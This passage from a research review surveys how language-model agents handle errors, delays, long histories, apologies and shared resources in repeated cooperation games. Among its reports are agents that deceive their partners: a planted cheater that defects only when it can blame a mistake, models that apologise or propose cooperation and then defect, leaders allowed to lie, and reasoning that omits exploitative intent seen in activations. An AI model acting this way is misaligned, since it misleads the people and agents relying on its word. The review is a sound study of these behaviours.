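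Fontana and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for two of their three models. In their 100-round games against random opponents, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often failed to retaliate even when the opponent cooperated less than 30% of the time, according to Pal and colleagues' summary. When its prompt included the full history, Llama 2 began cooperating unconditionally after round 50 with an opponent that always defected. Llama 3 was much less cooperative, except with an opponent that always cooperated.

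Differences between the models and between the opponents each explain part of the contrast. GPT-4 and Llama 3 both behaved much like Grim, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not. A random opponent that cooperates 90% of the time has a 35% chance of going ten rounds without defecting and almost no chance of going 100, so a Grim player spends most of a long game against it defecting. Only an opponent that never defects keeps a Grim player cooperating, which matches Llama 3's results.

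How forgiving a model appears also depends on the measure. Fontana and colleagues define forgiving so broadly that a model that cooperates out of habit would rate as highly forgiving, though it may not be responding to the defection at all. Under the simple ratio that Singh and colleagues define, a Forgiver facing an opponent that defects half the time would be 33% forgiving, even though it retaliates every time the opponent exploits it. It would forgive only after rounds in which it had defected itself.

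GPT-4's refusal to cooperate could reflect either a grudge-like rule or a sound calculation. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Constant defection earns the most points against an opponent that cooperates whatever happens, and it is also the equilibrium in a game with a known last round. The result therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

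Akata and colleagues then changed the prompt to mention that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, an idea they took from the Harvard experiment on misfires, and kept the opponent's moves the same. GPT-4 still defected in round 2 but returned to cooperation in round 3. The warning made it forgiving but not lenient, whereas most people in the noisy Harvard games did not punish a first defection. The test used one prompt and one 2023 model at temperature zero, but it suggests that the bleak figure calculated for GPT-4o at ε = 0.01 could change a great deal if the prompt mentioned errors. Pal and colleagues did not test this with their five models.

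## Live play with delayed, long or misread histories

GPT-4 forgave a defection once Akata and colleagues warned it that the other player could make mistakes, but the opponent in that game made none. A fuller test would let models choose move by move while a program randomly flipped or misreported some of their moves. A limited search found no paper that does this. Willis and colleagues flipped moves, but the moves came from code the models had written beforehand. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) adds random noise to the agents' messages in repeated games between models, but not to their moves.

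### An informal project with misfiring moves

The closest match is *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, a hobby project by a single developer, cortwave. Its agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from late 2025. Two agents exchanged a few messages and then played five rounds. Each agent earned 2 coins if both cooperated, and a lone defector gained 3 while the cooperator lost 1. Without errors, the agents cooperated until the last round, when most models other than Anthropic's defected because no later round remained.

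The developer then changed each intended cooperation to a defection with 10% probability. The agent whose move was changed knew this, but its opponent saw only a defection. The agents mostly kept cooperating, reasoning that the defection was probably an accident. At a rate of 20%, they began to retaliate after several defections in a row.

The post gives no sample sizes, so it can only illustrate the problem. The change at 20% could also occur without the agents becoming less forgiving. A player who always tries to cooperate defects by accident twice in a row in about 4% of five-round games at an error rate of 10%, and in about 13% at 20%. An agent that always forgave one defection and punished two in a row would therefore look tolerant at 10% and much harsher at 20%.

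cortwave also planted two kinds of cheater. One defected in every round and met retaliation after a round or two. The other defected only when it judged that the opponent could blame a mistake, and it did better. Hardly any of the Harvard subjects tried this.

### Retaliation that arrives late

Moves can also go through as intended but arrive late. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, put two agents into a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose once a second whether to cooperate or defect, and earned the standard payoffs for the pair of moves in force on a central server. A change of move took effect only after a fixed delay, when the opponent also learned of it.

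Here the opponent sees a defection as soon as it starts to earn extra points, but needs another full delay to respond. With a delay of 5 seconds, a defector earns 5 points a second instead of 3 for about 5 seconds, a gain of about 10 points, before retaliation can take effect. In the nightly report described earlier, by contrast, a player learns of a move only after it has earned its points.

The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Their prompts stated the delay and told them only to maximise their own reward. The prompts also described every agent's personality as highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not at all conscientious. For each model, the researchers ran ten games at each delay from 0 to 20 seconds and measured behaviour over the last 20 seconds of each game.

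In both models, mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Rounds in which one agent exploited the other followed the opposite pattern, and mutual defection hardly changed.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to slow retaliation. In one game, an agent noted that its opponent had not retaliated, mistook the 5-second delay for "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and defected, even though its prompt stated the delay. The agents also tended to return to cooperation soon after defecting, so a late punishment could hit a player who was already cooperating again and start a new round of exploitation. The researchers argue that the longest delays make defection even more tempting, but that responses come too slowly for these cycles to develop often.

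To check this account, they wrote a simple program that plays tit-for-tat with a probability of 80% or 90% and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. Two copies of it produced the same U shape, averaged over 500 trials per point. The language models played only ten games per point. The program shows that the explanation could produce the pattern, but not that the models behaved as they did for this reason, because it assumes that temptation grows with delay.

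The recovery at long delays may also be partly due to the short games. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20, the retaliation at second 40, and any response to that only as the game ends. A chain of exploitation has no time to develop, though it might in a longer game. The prompts also listed only the changes of the past 15 seconds. By the time a retaliation took effect 20 seconds later, the defection that provoked it could have dropped off the list, so the agent would see no reason for the retaliation.

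Nishimoto and colleagues point out that theorists have shown that players can keep cooperating despite late information if they wait long enough before responding. Their own agents had a reason not to wait, since each had to choose a move every second.

### How much history to show

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing more of the past helps an agent judge its partner. They used seven open-weight models released by 2025, in games of up to 500 rounds between two or three instances of the same model. The prompt showed everyone's moves in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and gave the chance of another round as 99%. They ran each combination three times and asked the models to reason in writing before each move.

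The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game (players pay into a shared pot that grows and is split equally), the traveler's dilemma (two players each claim a sum, and the lower claim earns a bonus) and a trust game (cooperating means relying on the other player not to take advantage). The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with 2 visible rounds and then with 80.

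| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
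| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as showing a "memory curse". Cooperation fell sharply in some of them, but the 18 also include Mistral's trust game, where it fell only from 38% to 35%. Larger models were also affected. With two visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in at least three-quarters of its moves in every game, but with 80 visible rounds it cooperated in 13% or fewer in every game except the prisoner's dilemma.

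In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapsed only in GPT-OSS-20B, and it did so even with short histories. The model cooperated in 85% of its moves with three visible rounds, 36% with five and 23% with ten. With no history, the seven models cooperated in between 3% and 82% of their moves, but with one visible round, all seven cooperated in at least 99%.

Once cooperation became fragile, much of the outcome depended on chance. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation across three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One run of almost complete cooperation and two of almost none would produce those figures.

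### Why longer records hurt

Liu and colleagues propose that a stray defection draws a retaliation, that both stay in the prompt, and that as defections accumulate, the model increasingly continues the pattern. To test whether the content of the record matters or only its length, they kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced up to 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, but less when more of the real history remained.

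This is the closest any of these live studies comes to observation error, because the agents kept playing from a record that misreported past moves. But every false entry was favourable, whereas a real monitoring fault would also produce false reports of defection.

The researchers also had agents that saw different amounts of history play together. In the trust game, the agent that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than its partner, which saw two. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. In the public goods game, replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones lowered the group's earnings. An agent that saw two rounds kept cooperating more than the two long-memory agents in its group, probably because it could no longer see earlier defections.

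The other evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, where words such as "trust" and "sustain" were rarer with long histories than with short ones, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with both. The models seem to have stopped planning for mutual benefit rather than become more suspicious.

To find out whether this kind of planning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. They had selected the examples for their style, not their final move, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Self-play can't separate the two explanations, because a model that always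 cooperated would also score 100%.

Leaving out the written reasoning often helped. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 100% of its moves when it answered directly and in 7% when it reasoned first. However, the paper highlights the game with the largest gap for each model. Average earnings at 80 visible rounds, with each round weighted 1% less than the one before, were more mixed. In the same trust game, Gemma earned 4.1 points a round without reasoning and 6.3 with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation pays 200 points a round and mutual defection about 100. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model that collapsed in that game, earned 132 without reasoning and 134 with it, so written reasoning cannot explain the collapse.

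### An old accident in the record

Liu and colleagues did not add errors to the models' moves, so the stray defections they describe were the models' own choices, with some randomness from the temperature setting. We can therefore only infer how a long record would change the effect of an accidental defection, but the arithmetic gives reason for concern.

Suppose that 1% of moves misfire. A record of the last two rounds then has about a 4% chance of containing at least one accidental defection, compared with about 80% for a record of the last 80 rounds. A memory-one player reacts to a misfire in the next round and can then move on, whereas a player who reacts to any defection in view has a reason to punish for 80 rounds. If it does punish, its own defections join the record, so it still has a reason to punish after the original accident has dropped out of view.

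Five models cooperated in essentially every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so their records held almost no defections, and their perfect scores don't show whether they would forgive one. Two players using Grim would also have scored 100%, and the calculations for GPT-4o's answers show how quickly cooperation between such players can collapse once some moves are carried out incorrectly. A better test would change one early move in the record to a defection and measure how long the model kept responding to it.

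A longer history is not necessarily harmful. One defection in 80 rounds is good evidence that a partner means to cooperate, and a player who counts defections before punishing makes better decisions with a longer record. Llama 3.3 became more lenient when Pal and colleagues showed it two past rounds instead of one. People also look back further in noisy games than in games without errors. The weaker models seem to struggle because they respond to each recorded defection instead of using it as evidence about how reliable the partner is.

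Liu and colleagues suggest giving agents ways to forget selectively or summarise the past. This would remove accidents from the record, but it would also help a partner who occasionally defects on purpose, since each defection would soon vanish. A summary that kept the number of defections but dropped the round-by-round list would partly prevent this.

### Mistaking tit-for-tat for constant defection

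A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct record. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from 2025. The model played 30-round games with the standard payoffs and no misfired moves against five fixed programs, 50 games against each. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round.

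After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the opponent was using and one about what move to make next. They recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The table shows how often the model identified the opponent's strategy after reasoning, and the average probability it gave to the best move before and after reasoning.

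| Opponent | Identified after reasoning | Best move, before reasoning | Best move, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the model's chance of choosing the best move. Against the other opponents, the best move was usually to defect, and the model leaned towards defecting whenever it was unsure. This does no harm against random play, where constant defection is the best reply. The high score against Grim is less impressive than it looks, because defecting is the best move once the model has provoked Grim.

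The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, but the average probability the model gave to defection rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Meanwhile, the probability it gave to the correct description of its opponent fell from 56% to 43%. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly classified the opponent as a constant defector and kept defecting.

In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat in which the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one example from round 10, the model was nearly certain that it faced tit-for-tat until it reread its own defection from round 3. Within a few sentences it abandoned that conclusion, and its probability of defecting rose.

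Part of the error, however, comes from the information available. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection have produced the same visible record, so reasoning alone cannot distinguish them. The paper acknowledges this. Cooperating once would distinguish them, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round. This test loses one point against a constant defector. With a 70% chance of another round, it raises the expected score if the model thinks the opponent has more than about a 22% chance of playing tit-for-tat. A model that treats its first guess as settled never runs this test.

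The same thing could happen if a misfire caused the first defection. The model would treat the opponent's single retaliation as hostile and retaliate in turn, and the retaliation would continue after the first defection had left the ten-round window. This is an inference from error-free games with one 14-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Leniency can end a cycle of mistaken retaliation, but the model would take advantage of a player who never punished defection. Against the program that always cooperated, it gave defection an average probability of 98% in the last ten rounds. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

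The researchers also decoded words from the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. In 74% of rounds, words related to exploitation were among the most likely decoded words but did not appear in the written reasoning. This figure is a rough indication, because a word counted if it ranked among the 20 most likely at any point in a long text. Still, it suggests that a model's stated reasons can omit concerns relevant to its next move.

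### Apologising, and then choosing a move

After a misfire, the player who made the mistake knows it was one, but the other player doesn't, and an apology is the obvious way to tell them. The apology only helps if the apologiser then cooperates and the other player believes it. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions in four recent models, namely GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

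Instead of live repeated play, each trial began with a prompt telling two instances of the same model how a round had just ended. Each instance then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's answers, both chose one more move, and the trial ended. In most trials the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. The prompts presented every defection as a choice, so the study measures apologies for deliberate defections, not accidental ones.

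GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral nearly always apologised when it had cooperated and the other player had defected. Claude's decisions depended heavily on past apologies. When it had defected while its partner cooperated, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both players had apologised in the previous round, but in only 23% if Claude alone had apologised.

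The next table shows how often each player cooperated on the move after one instance had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | The apologising defector cooperated | The exploited partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated after apologising, but Gemini's partner, another copy of Gemini, defected more than half the time. In Claude's trials without an apology, the defector cooperated in only 41% of cases and the partner in 46%, both lower than in trials with an apology. Because the models chose when to apologise, this doesn't prove that apologising increased cooperation. An instance already inclined to cooperate may be more likely to apologise.

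Mistral's apologies were a poor sign that it would cooperate. In the 30 trials where one instance had exploited the other and there was no earlier history, both instances apologised and then defected every time. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of trials when it had apologised and in 94% when it had not. A partner that relied on its apologies would often have lost out.

The agents' stated reasons were also a poor guide to what happened next. When an instance that had exploited its partner gave "repair trust" as its reason, the next round ended in mutual cooperation in about 74% of Claude's trials and 23% of Mistral's. Claude also once proposed that both should cooperate and then defected. In another trial it described the defecting option as the cooperative one, which looks like a misreading of the rules.

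In a further experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising instance take over some of the other's penalty. After one player defected against a cooperator, the defector had no penalty and the cooperator had 10 points, so a transfer of 5 would make them equal. Each model had 30 trials. GPT-5.5 offered a transfer in 29 trials and Gemini in 8, and all 37 led to mutual cooperation. Mistral offered one every time, averaging 3.5 points, but mutual cooperation followed only once. In 17 of its other trials, the instance that had taken on points cooperated but the other defected.

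Claude reached mutual cooperation in 3 of the 14 trials in which it paid and in 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but there is no sign that paying helped. With these models, whether a costly apology was more convincing than a free one, as economists would expect, depended on who received it.

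## Shared-resource and group-contribution games

In a two-player game, a player who suffers a defection knows who committed it. In a group that shares a stock of fish or pays into a common pot, members may see only the total, which doesn't show who took too much or paid too little. Retaliation is also hard to target, because overfishing or paying nothing harms everyone in the group, including those who did nothing wrong.

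Errors also happen more often in groups, because more players move in each round. If each move has a 0.1 probability of error, two cooperators get through a round without an error 81% of the time, and five cooperators only 59%. Five players who stop cooperating at the first defection would cooperate for 2.4 rounds on average, compared with about five rounds for a pair.

### One greedy fisher in a lake of 100 tons

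Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they all choose a catch at the same time, and the fish left over then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If the group catches 50 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so each agent can take 10 tons a month forever.

Suppose agent A takes 20 tons in month 1 and the others take 10 each. The group has caught 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. An agent who sees only the lake knows that 20 tons are missing but can't tell why. The lake would also hold 80 tons if all five agents had taken 12, or if everyone had taken 10 and the fish had multiplied by 1.6 instead of 2.

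The group's next move matters more than the lapse itself:

| Catches in month 2 | Total catch | Lake at the start of month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five take 6 | 30 | 100 |
| All five take 8 | 40 | 80 |
| All five take 10 | 50 | 60 |
| A takes 20 again, the others take 10 | 60 | 40 |
| A takes 10, two others retaliate by taking 20 | 70 | 20 |
| A takes 10, all four others try to take 20 | 80 (all there is) | 0 |

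In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can repair a lapse by going back to what they did before. Here, if the players go back to 10 tons each, the lake falls from 80 tons to 60 and then to 20, and they empty it in month 4. A single misfire can therefore empty the lake even if everyone keeps to the original agreement.

For the lake to recover, the group has to fish less than before. If everyone takes 6 tons in month 2, the lake is full again, but A has caught 26 tons over the two months and the others 16 each. Without the lapse, each would have caught 20. A can also exploit the others' patience. If A takes 20 tons every month and the others cut back to 7.5 each to protect the lake, A ends the year with 240 tons and the others with 90 each.

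Retaliation is worse, because if two agents answer A's lapse with large catches, the lake drops to 20 tons, and the group must stop fishing for two months and fish lightly in a third to refill it. If all four retaliate, nothing is left. To deter overfishing without depleting the lake, a group needs to know who took what and have a punishment that doesn't involve catching more fish.

### Survival in GovSim

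In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) have language models fish from a shared lake. Their simulation, GovSim, also includes a pasture shared by shepherds and a river polluted by factories, which follow the same numerical rules. Five instances of one model play for 12 simulated months, and the resource collapses permanently if it falls below 5 units. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time. The program then announces every agent's catch, and the agents discuss the results before the next month begins.

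GovSim measures cooperation without noise, because each agent knows exactly who overfished and regrowth is fixed. Each model played five runs in each of the three settings, at temperature zero. A run survives if the resource lasts all 12 months, and an agent can sustainably earn at most 120 units.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
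| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

An agent that earns 20 units has taken a fifth of a full lake, so most of the weaker groups emptied it in the first month. The gaps between the top three models are small given only 15 runs per model. For example, GPT-4o survived 8 times and GPT-4 Turbo 6 times.

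These groups failed even with perfect information, so poor monitoring can't explain their failures. Many of the models seem not to have worked out how much they could catch sustainably. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, without group discussion, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the largest catch that every agent could take without shrinking the resource. With this hint, groups survived four months longer on average.

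Discussion also reduced overuse. Among the four models that survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk. But the agents rarely used discussion to punish anyone. GPT-4 Turbo classified their remarks, and only 1% fell into the category that covers both punishing others and excusing oneself. A human annotator agreed with its labels 72% of the time, so the exact share is uncertain.

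Piatti and colleagues also tested how a group copes with an agent that deliberately overfishes. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15), a difference that could be due to chance. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4 and then cut back after the others discussed it.

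### One overfisher in a mixed group

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model, again without noise. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock from collapsing for 12 months in every run. The other models did so for two months at most. GPT-4o's agents caught less than the lake could sustain, 71 tons each, compared with the maximum of 120 for GPT-4 Turbo's agents.

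With the hint about the sustainable catch, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and both sizes of Llama 3 lasted the full 12 months instead of one or two. The hint supplied a calculation they had been missing, and they did not need a new motive to cooperate.

Curvo and colleagues then mixed capable models with GPT-4o mini, which on its own empties the lake in the first month.

| Group | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
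|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o mini | All | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o mini | A third | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o mini | None | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o mini | None | 3.7 |

In one of these games, the GPT-4o mini agent took 20 tons, as A did in the example above. A DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed this out by name, without threatening to retaliate, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o mini agent agreed to keep to 10 if everyone else did.

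That was a lenient response to a first offence, and it depended on an accurate public record. If the agents had seen only the state of the lake, they could not have identified the overfisher, and if the record had been wrong, the DeepSeek-V3 agent would have reproached an innocent agent. This is an inference, since the study contains no such errors.

The agreed limit of 10 tons each is no longer sustainable once the lake has dropped to 80 tons. Curvo and colleagues observed that the capable agents fished below their usual level when the lake needed to recover. The groups with four GPT-4 Turbo agents still lasted only 3.7 months on average, close to the four months calculated for a group that returns to 10 tons each, though other catch patterns could produce the same figure.

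### No discussion, and less of the record

In Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Theory of Scene*, the agents play GovSim without any discussion. Each agent sees the current level of the resource, every agent's past catches and its own label, from A0 to A4. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from February 2026, and played 50 games in each of the three settings. Survival here means the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, so the percentages aren't comparable with those of Piatti and colleagues.

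With a standard prompt that asks the model to reason and then act, the resource lasted 26.5% of the game, or about three rounds. In the first round, some agents asked for half the pool. A lone fisher could take that much every round, but five such requests would total two and a half times the stock.

Yuan and colleagues also tried prompts that have each agent predict what the others will do and then choose its best response. Survival rose to 46.5% with one of these prompts, was 32.2% with another, and fell to 16.4% with a third. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own share first, which can cause the collapse it expected.

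Their own prompt did much better, with 85.2% survival. It tells each agent to work out from the scene whether the resource is contested and then take the share that goes with its label. Part of the gain probably comes from telling the agents to divide a contested resource, which gives them much of the answer.

The researchers then hid the other agents' past catches, so each agent saw only the resource level and its own history. Survival was 81.5%, which was not a significant drop. This is imperfect monitoring because agents couldn't see who had used the resource, although their observations contained no random noise.

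It was an easy case of imperfect monitoring, however, because every agent had the same prompt and was trying to take a fair share. Agents that ignore the record aren't misled by its errors, but they also can't detect a member who takes double every month, and neither version of the game included one.

Even with the better prompt, the groups sometimes destroyed the resource by mistake. In games of 120 rounds, half of the pasture games had ended by round 12 and half of the river games by round 28. A constant risk of about 6% per round would end half of the games by round 12. Typically, the resource collapsed when agents that had been dividing the sustainable half of the stock among themselves suddenly divided all of it.

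These moves show the effect an execution error would have, though they are not execution errors in the sense used here because no program altered them. A pair playing the prisoner's dilemma can recover from an error after a few bad rounds, but the game ends once a group takes the whole stock.

### Random regrowth and a leader who may lie

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the game itself. After each harvest, the program multiplies the remaining stock by a random number drawn uniformly between 1 and 3, so the stock doubles on average. The maximum is still 100 units.

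Random regrowth makes it much harder to tell honest use from overuse. In the example of the five fishers, if all of them catch 10 tons, the lake still comes back at 80 or less in 30% of months because growth was weak. If one of them takes 20, the lake comes back at 80 or less in 50% of months, and in 25% it refills completely, which hides the extra catch. If someone takes 20 tons in one month out of ten, seeing a lake of 80 or less raises the chance that someone has just done so from 10% to only about 16%. A group that retaliated whenever the lake was low would usually do so when no one had overfished.

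Random growth also makes a fixed catch dangerous. If a group takes 50 tons every time, the lake holds less than 50 tons by the third harvest in about 27% of cases, even though nobody has broken the agreement. Good years can't make up for bad ones because the lake can't grow beyond 100 tons. A group that takes half the fish each time is much safer, since it would take five of the worst possible years in a row to push the lake below 5 tons.

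Faulkner and colleagues ran groups of eight agents for six cycles on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten runs per condition. Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed one, and some elected one each cycle from four candidates. The leader proposed a policy, and only the leader saw what each agent caught. It then wrote a report on the harvest for the group to discuss. The prompt encouraged agents to be honest in public in half the runs and allowed them to leave out information or lie in the other half.

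A leader's false report has the same effect as a public observation error, since everyone receives the same wrong account, but it is deliberate and can be exposed when the harvest statistics become available in later cycles. The prompts gave leaders different values. Prosocial leaders care about the group's income as well as their own, altruistic leaders put the group first, individualistic leaders care mostly about their own income, and competitive leaders want to earn more than the others.

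These are the shares of GPT-4o runs that survived all six cycles:

| Group of eight GPT-4o agents | Honesty encouraged | Lying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed leader, average of four types | 53% | 42% |
| – prosocial | 90% | 70% |
| – altruistic | 80% | 90% |
| – individualistic | 40% | 10% |
| – competitive | 0% | 0% |
| Elected leader, average of three mixes of candidates | 63% | 57% |
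| – mostly self-interested candidates | 50% | 10% |

Permission to lie seems to have harmed groups most when the leader or the candidates were self-interested, and little when they were not. But each of these conditions had only ten runs, so even a fall from 50% to 10% could be due to chance. Among groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents encouraged to be honest, 90% survived with elected leaders, 47% with a fixed leader, and none without a leader.

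The study supports leadership as a remedy more clearly than it supports elections. In the elected groups, four of the eight agents had assigned values, and the altruistic and prosocial ones fished lightly. In a fixed-leader group, only the leader had assigned values. Some of the advantage of elections may therefore come from the more generous members rather than the vote.

The effect of noise is also unknown, because every group faced random regrowth. GPT-4o groups without a leader never survived in this study, while Piatti and colleagues' GPT-4o groups survived more than half the time. However, the two studies also differ in group size and in who sees the catches.

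### A lake that shrinks

A resource can also change permanently. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the lake's maximum stock either stays at 100 or declines over the game to 65 or 56. The decline doesn't reverse, so it isn't noise, but an agent that looked only at the falling stock could mistake it for overfishing and retaliate, which would make the shortage worse.

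Each of five agents needs 7 tons per round to live and can use savings to cover a shortfall. An agent that runs out leaves the game. In half the groups, the agents could also write laws in Python, test them and vote on them. Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model in each condition. The last two columns give the share of runs that reached round 12 without any agent starving.

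| Lake's maximum | Sustainable catch at the end | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The original problem is still not trivial for newer models. Even when the lake was large enough for everyone, groups without laws failed almost half the time. Laws appeared to help there, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21). In the smallest lake, five agents could survive only by getting resources from outside it or by reducing their number.

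Laws let a group punish one member without sacrificing any fish, which the fishers in the worked example could not do. Agents could penalize large catches or expel a member. Proposals to expel a named agent made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed. Catch limits made up 46.6% of proposals, and 35.4% of them passed.

The ballot's description of an expulsion also affected the vote. Rehm had the models vote again on one law with small changes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The agents' reluctance to expel a named member would protect a falsely accused agent, but also a persistent overfisher.

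### Paying to punish, and declining to pay

In a public goods game, the group builds up a resource instead of using one up. Suppose five players have 10 points each and can put any number of them into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. Each point a player contributes returns only 0.4 points to that player, so each player earns the most by keeping everything. If everyone contributes all their points, each earns 20, but if one player keeps everything, that player earns 26 and the others earn 16. Players who see only their own payout can then tell that 10 points are missing, but not who kept them.

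Some versions let players spend points to reduce the income of a particular player, which avoids punishing the whole group but requires knowing whom to punish. Suppose that spending 1 point takes 3 away from the target, and that each full contribution has a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as zero. Even if everyone contributes in full, the record falsely shows at least one player as a free-rider in 41% of rounds. If the other four players each spend a point punishing that player, they lose 4 points in total and the innocent player loses 12. The innocent player ends the round with 8 points, less than the 10 they started with. On average, such mistakes reduce the group's earnings by 8%, and they make contributing look like a bad decision.

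Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models that reason at length before answering tend to free-ride in a repeated public goods game. Agents in the game could spend their own resources to reward contributors or penalise free-riders. Some conventional models kept up high contributions, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate. Reasoning models may free-ride because they can easily calculate the individual benefit of keeping their points and then act on it.

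More reasoning helped in Rehm's smallest lake, where it raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All 11 successful groups survived by removing members. The reasoning seems to have helped the agents plan: they recognized that the lake couldn't feed five and then passed a law in time. In the trust game that Liu and colleagues studied, however, Llama 3.3 cooperated far less when it reasoned first. Whether reasoning helps a group seems to depend on whether its main problem is planning or resisting private gain.

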